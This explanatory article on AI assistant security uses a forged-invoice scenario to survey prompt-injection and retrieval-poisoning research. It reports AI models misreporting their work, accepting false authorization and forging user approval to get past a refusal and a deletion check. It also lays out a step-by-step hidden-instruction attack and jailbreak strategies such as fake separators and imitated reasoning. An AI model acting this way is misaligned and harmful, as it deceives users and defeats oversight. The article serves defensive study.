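During training, Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag episodes in which a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic didn't choose these tasks to provoke false reports.

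One of Anthropic's examples shows how a model without tools can invent a check. An early version of Mythos 5.1 was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game, in a chat where it couldn't run code. It wrote two candidate strategies and, without having run either, reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively".

Anthropic examined the model's internal activity at those words, using a second system that translates such activity into plain language. In the translation, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment. This suggests that the model had the information it needed to be honest, so a clearer notice that it couldn't run code might not have prevented the false report. However, the translation is a machine's interpretation, and this is a single case from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

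Models can also mislead by leaving out how they got an answer. Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks without network access, where the supplied files already contained the solution, such as in a newer release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A user may mistake such a reply for independent work.

Software can catch the simplest false claims by logging every tool call and comparing the log with the model's final message. If the assistant reports that it searched the payment records and the log contains no such search, the report is false. This comparison needs no outside information, so developers can use it even in an isolated system. It shows only whether a call took place, so someone still has to check whether the result supports the answer.

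### False facts and false permission

Even an isolated model has to read the user's request and any attached file, such as the forged invoice. Either can contain a false fact, such as that the supplier moved its account in March, or a false authorization, such as that the finance director has already approved the payment. The attacker doesn't have to hide a command in the text, because an assistant that believes the false statement may recommend the payment just by following its ordinary instructions.

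An isolated assistant can check an email's claim that a director approved something only against the rest of the text. It might notice that the email gives two different dates for the approval, or that the director's name doesn't match the one in the signature. But if an attacker wrote the whole email, he can make these details consistent. The assistant could detect the lie by checking the firm's approval log, but it can't access the log while isolated.

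Current models sometimes accept permission that they can't verify. Anthropic's alignment tests measure "accepting unverifiable authorization," in which a model treats a claim of authority or permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline to do. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Claude Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5.

The result comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. One AI model played the user and probed the model under test, and another scored the tested model's behaviour on a ten-point scale. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. They don't show how often a false authorization would work on a real firm's assistant. Anthropic also didn't compare models with and without access to a record of approvals, so the test doesn't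 measure how much checking that record would help.

A cautious assistant can ask for confirmation, but in an isolated system it can only ask the person in the conversation, who may be the attacker. Some models don't wait for a person to answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI published the findings. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. It also frequently considered that the exercise might be a simulation, which may have made it less careful than in real work.

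A false authorization can come from another AI system. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had asked a second AI agent to post a code review. The second agent refused to post it without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had not written the review and had typed only "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command.

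In another case, software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of the user approving it, but the user had never written those words. The requirement failed because the software accepted the model's account instead of checking the user's messages, which contained no approval. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions, in this or other ways, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

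## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A forged approval works only if the model accepts it as real. An attacker can also try a prompt injection, which puts instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them against its user's wishes.

### How an invoice can redirect a payment

Suppose the fraudster who sent the $18,400 invoice guesses that the firm uses an AI assistant. The attack could go as follows.

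1. He prepares an ordinary-looking invoice and adds a passage addressed to the assistant. It tells the assistant to treat the new account as already verified, to pay at once and to leave the passage out of its reply. He sets it in white type on a white background so that the clerk won't see it.
2. The clerk forwards the email and asks the assistant to pay the invoice.
3. The assistant calls a tool that extracts the text of the attachment. Extraction usually discards colour, so the hidden passage comes out looking like the rest of the invoice.
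4. The application adds the extracted text to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model.
5. The model writes what comes next. If its training holds, it asks for the payment records or tells the clerk about the strange passage. If not, it requests a payment to the new account.
6. The application carries out the request. The clerk has given the assistant permission to pay, and a payment request looks the same whether the clerk's words or the attacker's led to it.
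7. The model tells the clerk that it has verified and paid the invoice.

The attacker needs one email to reach the assistant and one mistake at the fifth step. He doesn't have to break into the firm's computers. He doesn't have to choose a victim either, since, as Anthropic points out, he can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through a document, and its victim is usually the user. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions, usually to make the model break the developer's rules, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount. Indirect prompt injection goes back to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, *Not What You've Signed Up For*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues,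 2026) credits them and Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

Models now resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. OpenAI tests both with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's results imply failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones. The direct and indirect tests use different tasks, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable. OpenAI also used this kind of automated attacker to train both models, so they may do better on these tests than they would against an unfamiliar attacker.

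### Why there is no fixed boundary

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, someone types a database command into a box meant for a name, and a carelessly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change the command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It has only the labels on each message, which it learned to respect in training and which attackers can imitate. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in a large public competition into 27 strategies. One used fake separators and formatting, and another used fake messages from the user and the assistant. When the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on a range of models, those using these two strategies worked about 30% of the time. An application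 can remove genuine labels from incoming text, but text that resembles a label may still influence the model.

The strategy with the highest success rate in the competition, at 4.3%, was to imitate the model's reasoning. The attacker writes text that looks like the model's private reasoning and ends in a decision to take the harmful action, and the model may continue from that decision.

Training a model never to act on instructions in a document would stop it from following instructions that the user wants followed. The invoice also asks for payment within 30 days to a stated account, with a reference number. A stranger wrote those instructions, but the clerk wants the assistant to follow them if the invoice is genuine. Similarly, a programmer who asks an agent to install a package wants it to follow the package's installation guide. Whether an instruction belongs to the task depends on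 what the user wants, and the model has to infer that from text that includes what the attacker wrote.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the resulting paper, so some of the companies under test helped to run the competition.

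Of the 41 scenarios Dziemian and colleagues wrote, 18 involved tools for work such as finance and healthcare, 15 involved writing code, and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark a different email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work, which makes them harder to spot than a sudden request to wipe a disk.

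An attack usually had to pass two tests to count as successful. Software checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the model's reply kept the attack hidden from the user. The second test matters because many users read only the final message. A log of every tool call may contain the evidence, but it is often too long and complicated to inspect effectively.

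Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

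These rates are lower because an attack had to be hidden from the user to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Users might have noticed the attacks that didn't pass the judge, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

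In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. The fraudster who sends the invoice doesn't know what the clerk asked for or what the firm's tools are called. But participants had only one turn to influence the model, so the competition did not test attacks that build up over a long exchange. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They add that even a low rate is a meaningful risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside items a day.

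Attacks had the highest average success rate, 4.82%, in tool-use scenarios, the group that most resembles the accounts assistant. The average was 3.13% in scenarios where the model operates a screen and 2.51% in coding scenarios. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar material in safety training.

The researchers also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 of these that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore benefit from practising on the strongest one. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks that worked on weak ones will learn little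 about its weaknesses.

Some attacks worked in other scenarios and against other models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The participant told the models that they were inside a simulation and presented the injected instructions as settings on a control panel. The attacks worked on models from different companies, which suggests that the weakness comes from something the companies' training methods share.

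### Benchmark figures and how to read them

Gray Swan has since built benchmarks from newer scenarios and attacks. It removes duplicates and then keeps only attacks that work on several models, so the average attack in a benchmark is much stronger than the average attempt in a competition. The usual metric is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario, averaged over scenarios.

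Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's card for Astra, also from September, covers 1,810 attacks.

| Attack set | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic, July |
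| 1,130 attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic, July |
| 1,130 attacks | Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic, July |
| 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July |
| 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Anthropic, July |
| 1,804 attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic, September |
| 1,804 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic, September |
| 1,804 attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic, September |
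| 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September |

Within the July set, attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. Opus 5's 2.0% should not be compared with Astra's 8.5%, because the figures come from different attacks. Attacks succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time on one set and 27.0% on the other, and Opus 5's rate more than doubled when Anthropic moved to the larger set. The two September sets are nearly the same size and draw on competitions from the same period, so Fable 5.1 probably does resist attacks better than Astra. The size of the difference is uncertain because neither company states that the sets match.

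Safeguards outside the model also make the results harder to compare. In July, Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, but ran other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave on its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, often Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the benchmark, though the success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

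The way Gray Swan collects attacks also biases the results. Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in it. Anthropic's September card leaves out models that the recent competitions had targeted. Its July card includes one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that the result isn't comparable.

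A company's own tests can also rank models differently from other benchmarks. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77% of the time against Sol, TechRepublic reports. On the July benchmark, however, Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

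1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

According to Anthropic's July card, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15).

The gap arises because 3.1% is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose a model faces 100 scenarios. In 78 of them no attack works, and in the other 22 each attempt works 14.1% of the time. The average for one attempt is 22 × 14.1%, divided by 100, or 3.1%. After 15 attempts, an attacker has a 90% chance of success in each of the 22 weak scenarios and still none in the rest. The average is then 22 × 90%, divided by 100, or about 20%.

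These 22 weak scenarios are hypothetical, and other patterns would fit Sol's two figures equally well. But any variation in how weak the scenarios are produces a gap in the same direction, because extra attempts add nothing where attacks never work or where one has already worked. In the example, the average could never exceed 22%, however many attempts were made, whereas the simple formula would approach 100%.

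On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so the observed rate fell further below the expected rate as attempts increased.

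Anthropic's July card also contains direct evidence that weakness can be concentrated in particular scenarios. In a test of screen-operating agents, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With thinking enabled, so that the model reasoned at length before acting, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Every success came in a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.6%. If the overall rate had applied evenly, at least one attack would probably have succeeded in about nine of the scenarios.

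An average such as 3.1% is therefore a poor forecast for the firm with the accounts assistant. Attacks may almost never work against its own combination of tools, documents and instructions, or 15 emails may give the fraudster a 90% chance of success. The firm can find out only by testing that combination. Repeated attempts are also risky for the fraudster, since each failed email gives someone another chance to notice the fraud.

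### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failure. A real attacker can be adaptive, meaning that they study a failed attempt, change the wording and try again. A program can automate this by generating many candidate attacks, observing the model's response to each and revising the most promising ones.

A fixed list of attacks can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, because a developer can train the model to withstand everything on the list while a new wording still gets through. TechRepublic reports that one version of an attack using imitation reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement against a known technique doesn't show that the newer model would resist a different one.

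In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued for adaptive testing. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human ingenuity to tailor attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, more than 90% of the tailored attacks succeeded. As the title suggests, a developer has to settle on a defence first, and an attacker can then design an attack to defeat it.

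Anthropic now uses an adaptive attacker called Shade, built by Gray Swan, to test its coding agents. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then runs Shade on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic also reported results from a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks.

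| Model, with thinking | Success per attempt, earlier Shade | Success per attempt, stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

The tasks were the same in both columns, so the 2.68% success rate depended largely on the attacker. Nobody could have predicted the second column from the first, as even the models' ranking changed, with Opus 5 going from second best to worst.

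Fable 5.1's figures also depend on which model answered. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 replaced it for about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is strong evidence for the new model, but users of the product were also exposed to Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in September, which helps to explain why Opus 5 did worse against the earlier Shade then than in July, when the rate was 0.56%. Replacement can't fully explain the 90.93%, because Anthropic found that the stronger attacker had also beaten Opus 5 itself.

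Anthropic regards this attacker as far more privileged than a real one, since it practises on the same scenarios used in the test and has 200 attempts at each. Outsiders usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This objection is fair for a private system like the accounts assistant, but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can buy. An attacker can practise on his own copy for as long as he likes, then put the finished attack in a public code repository, though he still can't see each user's private files and instructions. The 90.93% is best treated as a warning that determined preparation makes an attack more likely to succeed, not as the risk of an ordinary coding session.

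### Stronger models are not always safer

Anthropic's browser test shows that firms can't rely on buying the most capable model to protect themselves, because robustness doesn't necessarily come with general ability. In July, Anthropic tested its models on 129 simulated browsing tasks, with ten attempts per task. Each task contained an attack that the model was certain to see. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in the following shares of attempts.

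| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

In a browser, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model in this group, about 32 times as often as against the cheaper Sonnet 5. On the July Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was lower for Mythos 5 (2.6%) than for Sonnet 5 (5.9%). When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A buyer who saw only that result would have had no reason to expect the model to do so poorly in a browser.

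The origin of the browser attacks may explain part of the difference. According to the September card, professional testers first developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then reused them on newer ones. Models that share weaknesses with Opus 4.7 will do badly, while others may look safer than they would against attacks designed for them. In the September version, which had 110 tasks, Sonnet 5 again did best at 0.28%, followed by Opus 5 at 2.09% and Fable 5.1 at 2.64%. Anthropic's products add protections that bring these rates to or near zero.

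The public competition showed a similar pattern across companies. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, more capable models were less vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. Because models in the same family share much of their training, Dziemian and colleagues think that how a model is trained matters more than how capable it is.

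Extended reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. It made Kimi K2 somewhat more robust, reducing the success rate of reused attacks from 35% to 30%. In the September tests, Opus 5 also did better with thinking when operating a screen. But it did slightly worse with thinking against the stronger Shade, at 90.93% compared with 84.94% without.

Small models can resist hidden instructions well when developers train them to. Claude Haiku 5.5, a low-cost model for quick and repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less robust than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. Fable 5.1 also failed mostly in that setting, with a failure rate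 of 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

Newer models have usually improved on their predecessors. On the attacks reused from the competition, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. OpenAI found a sharper contrast using a simulated message board, which an agent could encounter during a browsing task. Its posts contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is much higher than ordinary users would see.

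A model can improve on published tests and still have weaknesses elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the more resistant of the two. But Anthropic also warns in the card's summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. A firm that moves its accounts assistant to a newer model should therefore repeat its own attack tests, using the invoices, tools and permissions the assistant will have at work.

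## False sources that contain no instructions

The fraudster could announce the new bank account on a web page that resembles the supplier's, and leave the hidden passage out of his invoice. An assistant that treats the page as genuine may recommend the payment while following only the clerk's instructions.

A poisoned source is a page, document or database entry that someone has planted or altered to mislead a model with false information. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, distinguishes planted documents that serve as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. The difference matters for defence because a model that never obeys commands in tool results still has to judge whether the information in them is true.

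### Reviews, policies and recommendations

Fake product reviews are a clear case of poisoning. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. They were following only their users' requests for a recommendation.

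A forged policy document is harder to classify because policies are full of commands. Suppose someone puts a forged file in the firm's shared drive stating that payments under $20,000 need no phone call, and the assistant skips the call. The file is false about who issued it. The clerk wants the assistant to follow company policy, so skipping the call would be right if the document were genuine, even though the assistant seems to have obeyed a stranger.

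One way to distinguish a poisoned source from an injection is to ask whether the user would want the model to act on the text if everything in it were true. If so, the text is a poisoned source. If the user would still object, as with a command to send payment records to an outsider, it is an injection. Attackers can combine the two by backing a hidden command with a false claim that the finance director approved it.

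By this test, a page that states a false fact and recommends an action is also a poisoned source, but it can do as much harm as an injection. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. For each of ten requests, they invented a skill and planted three search results praising it. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill and gave the install command all ten times. A user who ran such a command would install whatever the attacker had put there.

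Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten invented skills. But it also gave no useful answers when the researchers repeated the requests with genuine search results, and in eight cases it rejected the real agent software the skills were meant for. Some of its resistance therefore came from distrusting the whole subject.

Chen and colleagues also compared false evidence with commands by hiding text in parts of a web page that software reads but people don't see, and varying only the wording. Against Gemini 3 Flash, commands addressed to the model succeeded in 2.3% of cases, and statements written as evidence succeeded in 18.2%. Both were weak against most of the 13 models tested, averaging 0.3% and 2.4%. Openly visible fake sources succeeded more often, averaging 14.2% for a single page posing as an institution's, 24.8% for three seemingly separate sources, and 37.2% for a set of pages that cited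 one another.

### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a planted text must do to succeed against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the usual arrangement for document search, software converts the question and every text into lists of numbers and uses them to find the best matches.

A planted text works only if the software retrieves it for the chosen question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it closely but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may not match closely enough to be retrieved. To meet both conditions, Zou and colleagues put the question first and then added a passage of about 30 words that GPT-4 had written to support the false answer. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage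 says that Tim Cook has left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

For each of 100 questions, they planted five such texts in a collection of 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The model, Google's PaLM 2, read the five texts that best matched each question. Without an attack, it answered 70% of the questions correctly. The table compares the full attack with partial versions.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
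|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question with a command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Nearly everything the model read was planted, and it had instructions to answer from the texts supplied. A careful person in that position would probably have given the same answers, so the 97% does not measure gullibility.

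*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes a related objection, that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. Zou and colleagues had diluted the planted texts to about a tenth of the total by retrieving 50 texts instead of five. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one set of questions that require combining facts. Both findings can be true, because few of the other 45 texts may have contained the correct answer.

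Simple defenses did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. A test for unnatural language also failed because the passages were fluent.

These experiments used models now several generations old. Much of the later work also gives the attacker unusual advantages. Tran and colleagues note that many published attacks require inside knowledge of the retrieval software or the model, and that texts optimised for retrieval often read unnaturally.

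### Newer models and search agents

False documents can also mislead modern agents, even though these agents choose their own queries and can look for a second opinion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers invented a false conclusion, had a model write documents supporting it, and added these to the agents' search results. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion rose from zero without a planted document to 54.7% with one, averaged over two agent designs and three models.

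The models could spot these falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, all judged misleading when asked to verify them. Those three still accepted the claims when the claims came up during a longer task.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Placing the documents near the top or the bottom of the search results made little difference.

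Bi and colleagues ran a similar test on shopping advice. They mixed 770 pages promoting fake brands into about 72,000 real pages and gave ten agents 120 product questions. They then measured how often the agents recommended a fake brand, even weakly, after coming across it. When the fake pages contained only unsupported claims, the rates ranged from 26.6% to 59.7%, depending on the model. When the pages also included ratings, certificates and test reports, the range was 31.7% to 69.4%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% to 51.6%, while the rate for Kimi-K3 barely changed.

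These results look much worse than those of Chen and colleagues, whose attacks had overall success rates of 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies used different models and questions. Chen and colleagues asked about health, finance, law and consumer technology, where a model may be less likely to recommend an unknown name. Bi and colleagues also counted phrases as mild as "worth considering" as recommendations. A low attack success rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist planted pages on another subject.

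Warnings help some models far more than others. When Bi and colleagues warned the models in the prompt about poisoned evidence, Kimi-K3's rate on the most elaborate fakes fell from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 46.8% to 42.9%. The warning also made the models process about a quarter more text and made the answers of all ten slightly less useful. Letting a model reason before it acted also helped. It reduced Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 50.3% to 34.2% without the warning and from 43.3% to 23.5% with it.

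An attacker can plant false content on a website he doesn't own. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) identifies pages that users can edit or comment on as the easiest place to do this, because anyone can write the text and search engines retrieve it on the site's reputation. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that such pages made up 17% to 23% of those retrieved by three open-source research agents. Many were Reddit threads, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same ones for differently worded questions.

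Zhang and colleagues then simulated adding about 13 words to the search summary of one frequently retrieved page per topic to promote an invented product or business. With the most susceptible agent, the altered summary appeared in 60.6% of runs, and the final report named the invented product or business in 30.7%. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model, so current products may be more resistant. Products also differ in their exposure to user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's, though either system may have read pages it didn't cite.

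After an early version of the paper drew publicity, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that their forum was under attack and changed its rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agent on 460 questions adapted from related forums, and one altered page led it to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

### Kremlin-aligned websites

The experimenters control which planted pages an agent can find, but on the open web, exposure depends on what people have planted and what users ask. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Researchers suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may be trying to get chatbots to repeat its claims, a tactic they named "LLM grooming".

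The German edition alone has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech report on an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR. Leaked documents show that a separate operation by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions, planned about 200,000 German web pages, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that the plan worked.

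Several organisations have tried to measure the effect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported the results. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by one sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream media had barely covered, and reported the results in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

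| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers or queries |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Answers repeating the Pravda network's false claims | 33% |
| Demos, 2026 | Answers supporting or amplifying the outlet's claims | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Answers repeating contested or false claims | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| NDR, 2026 | Queries for which chatbots cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |

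The figures differ so much partly because the audits counted different things. NDR counted only citations of the network itself, so it would miss a claim that reached the chatbot through another site. Its journalists warn that the network also exploits Wikipedia. Critics of NewsGuard's audit objected that it had counted some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. In the Demos study, 52% of answers directly rebutted the outlet's claims, and another 31% used its narratives without mentioning their source.

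The choice of questions matters even more. NewsGuard, Demos and GDI all asked about subjects on which Russian outlets had made false or contested claims. Their results show how chatbots handle those subjects, but not how often ordinary users get similar answers.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network's operators have successfully targeted chatbots. Another is that the chatbots have run into data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so a search returns mostly propaganda. GDI's results fit the second explanation well, since it chose its topics for their lack of coverage. Both can be true, because a propagandist can seek out a void and fill it. But if voids are the main cause, reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help more than the alarm over grooming suggests.

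In a data void, a chatbot finds few or no correct texts to compare with the planted ones, much as PaLM 2 did in the PoisonedRAG experiment. The planted pages may also seem to confirm one another. Lawfare describes how a false story spreads through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

### Why three pages can be worth no more than one

Agreement between sources is good evidence when each source could have disagreed. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on a claim and finds a page that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become four to one, or 80%. With three pages, the rule is

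odds afterwards = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃,

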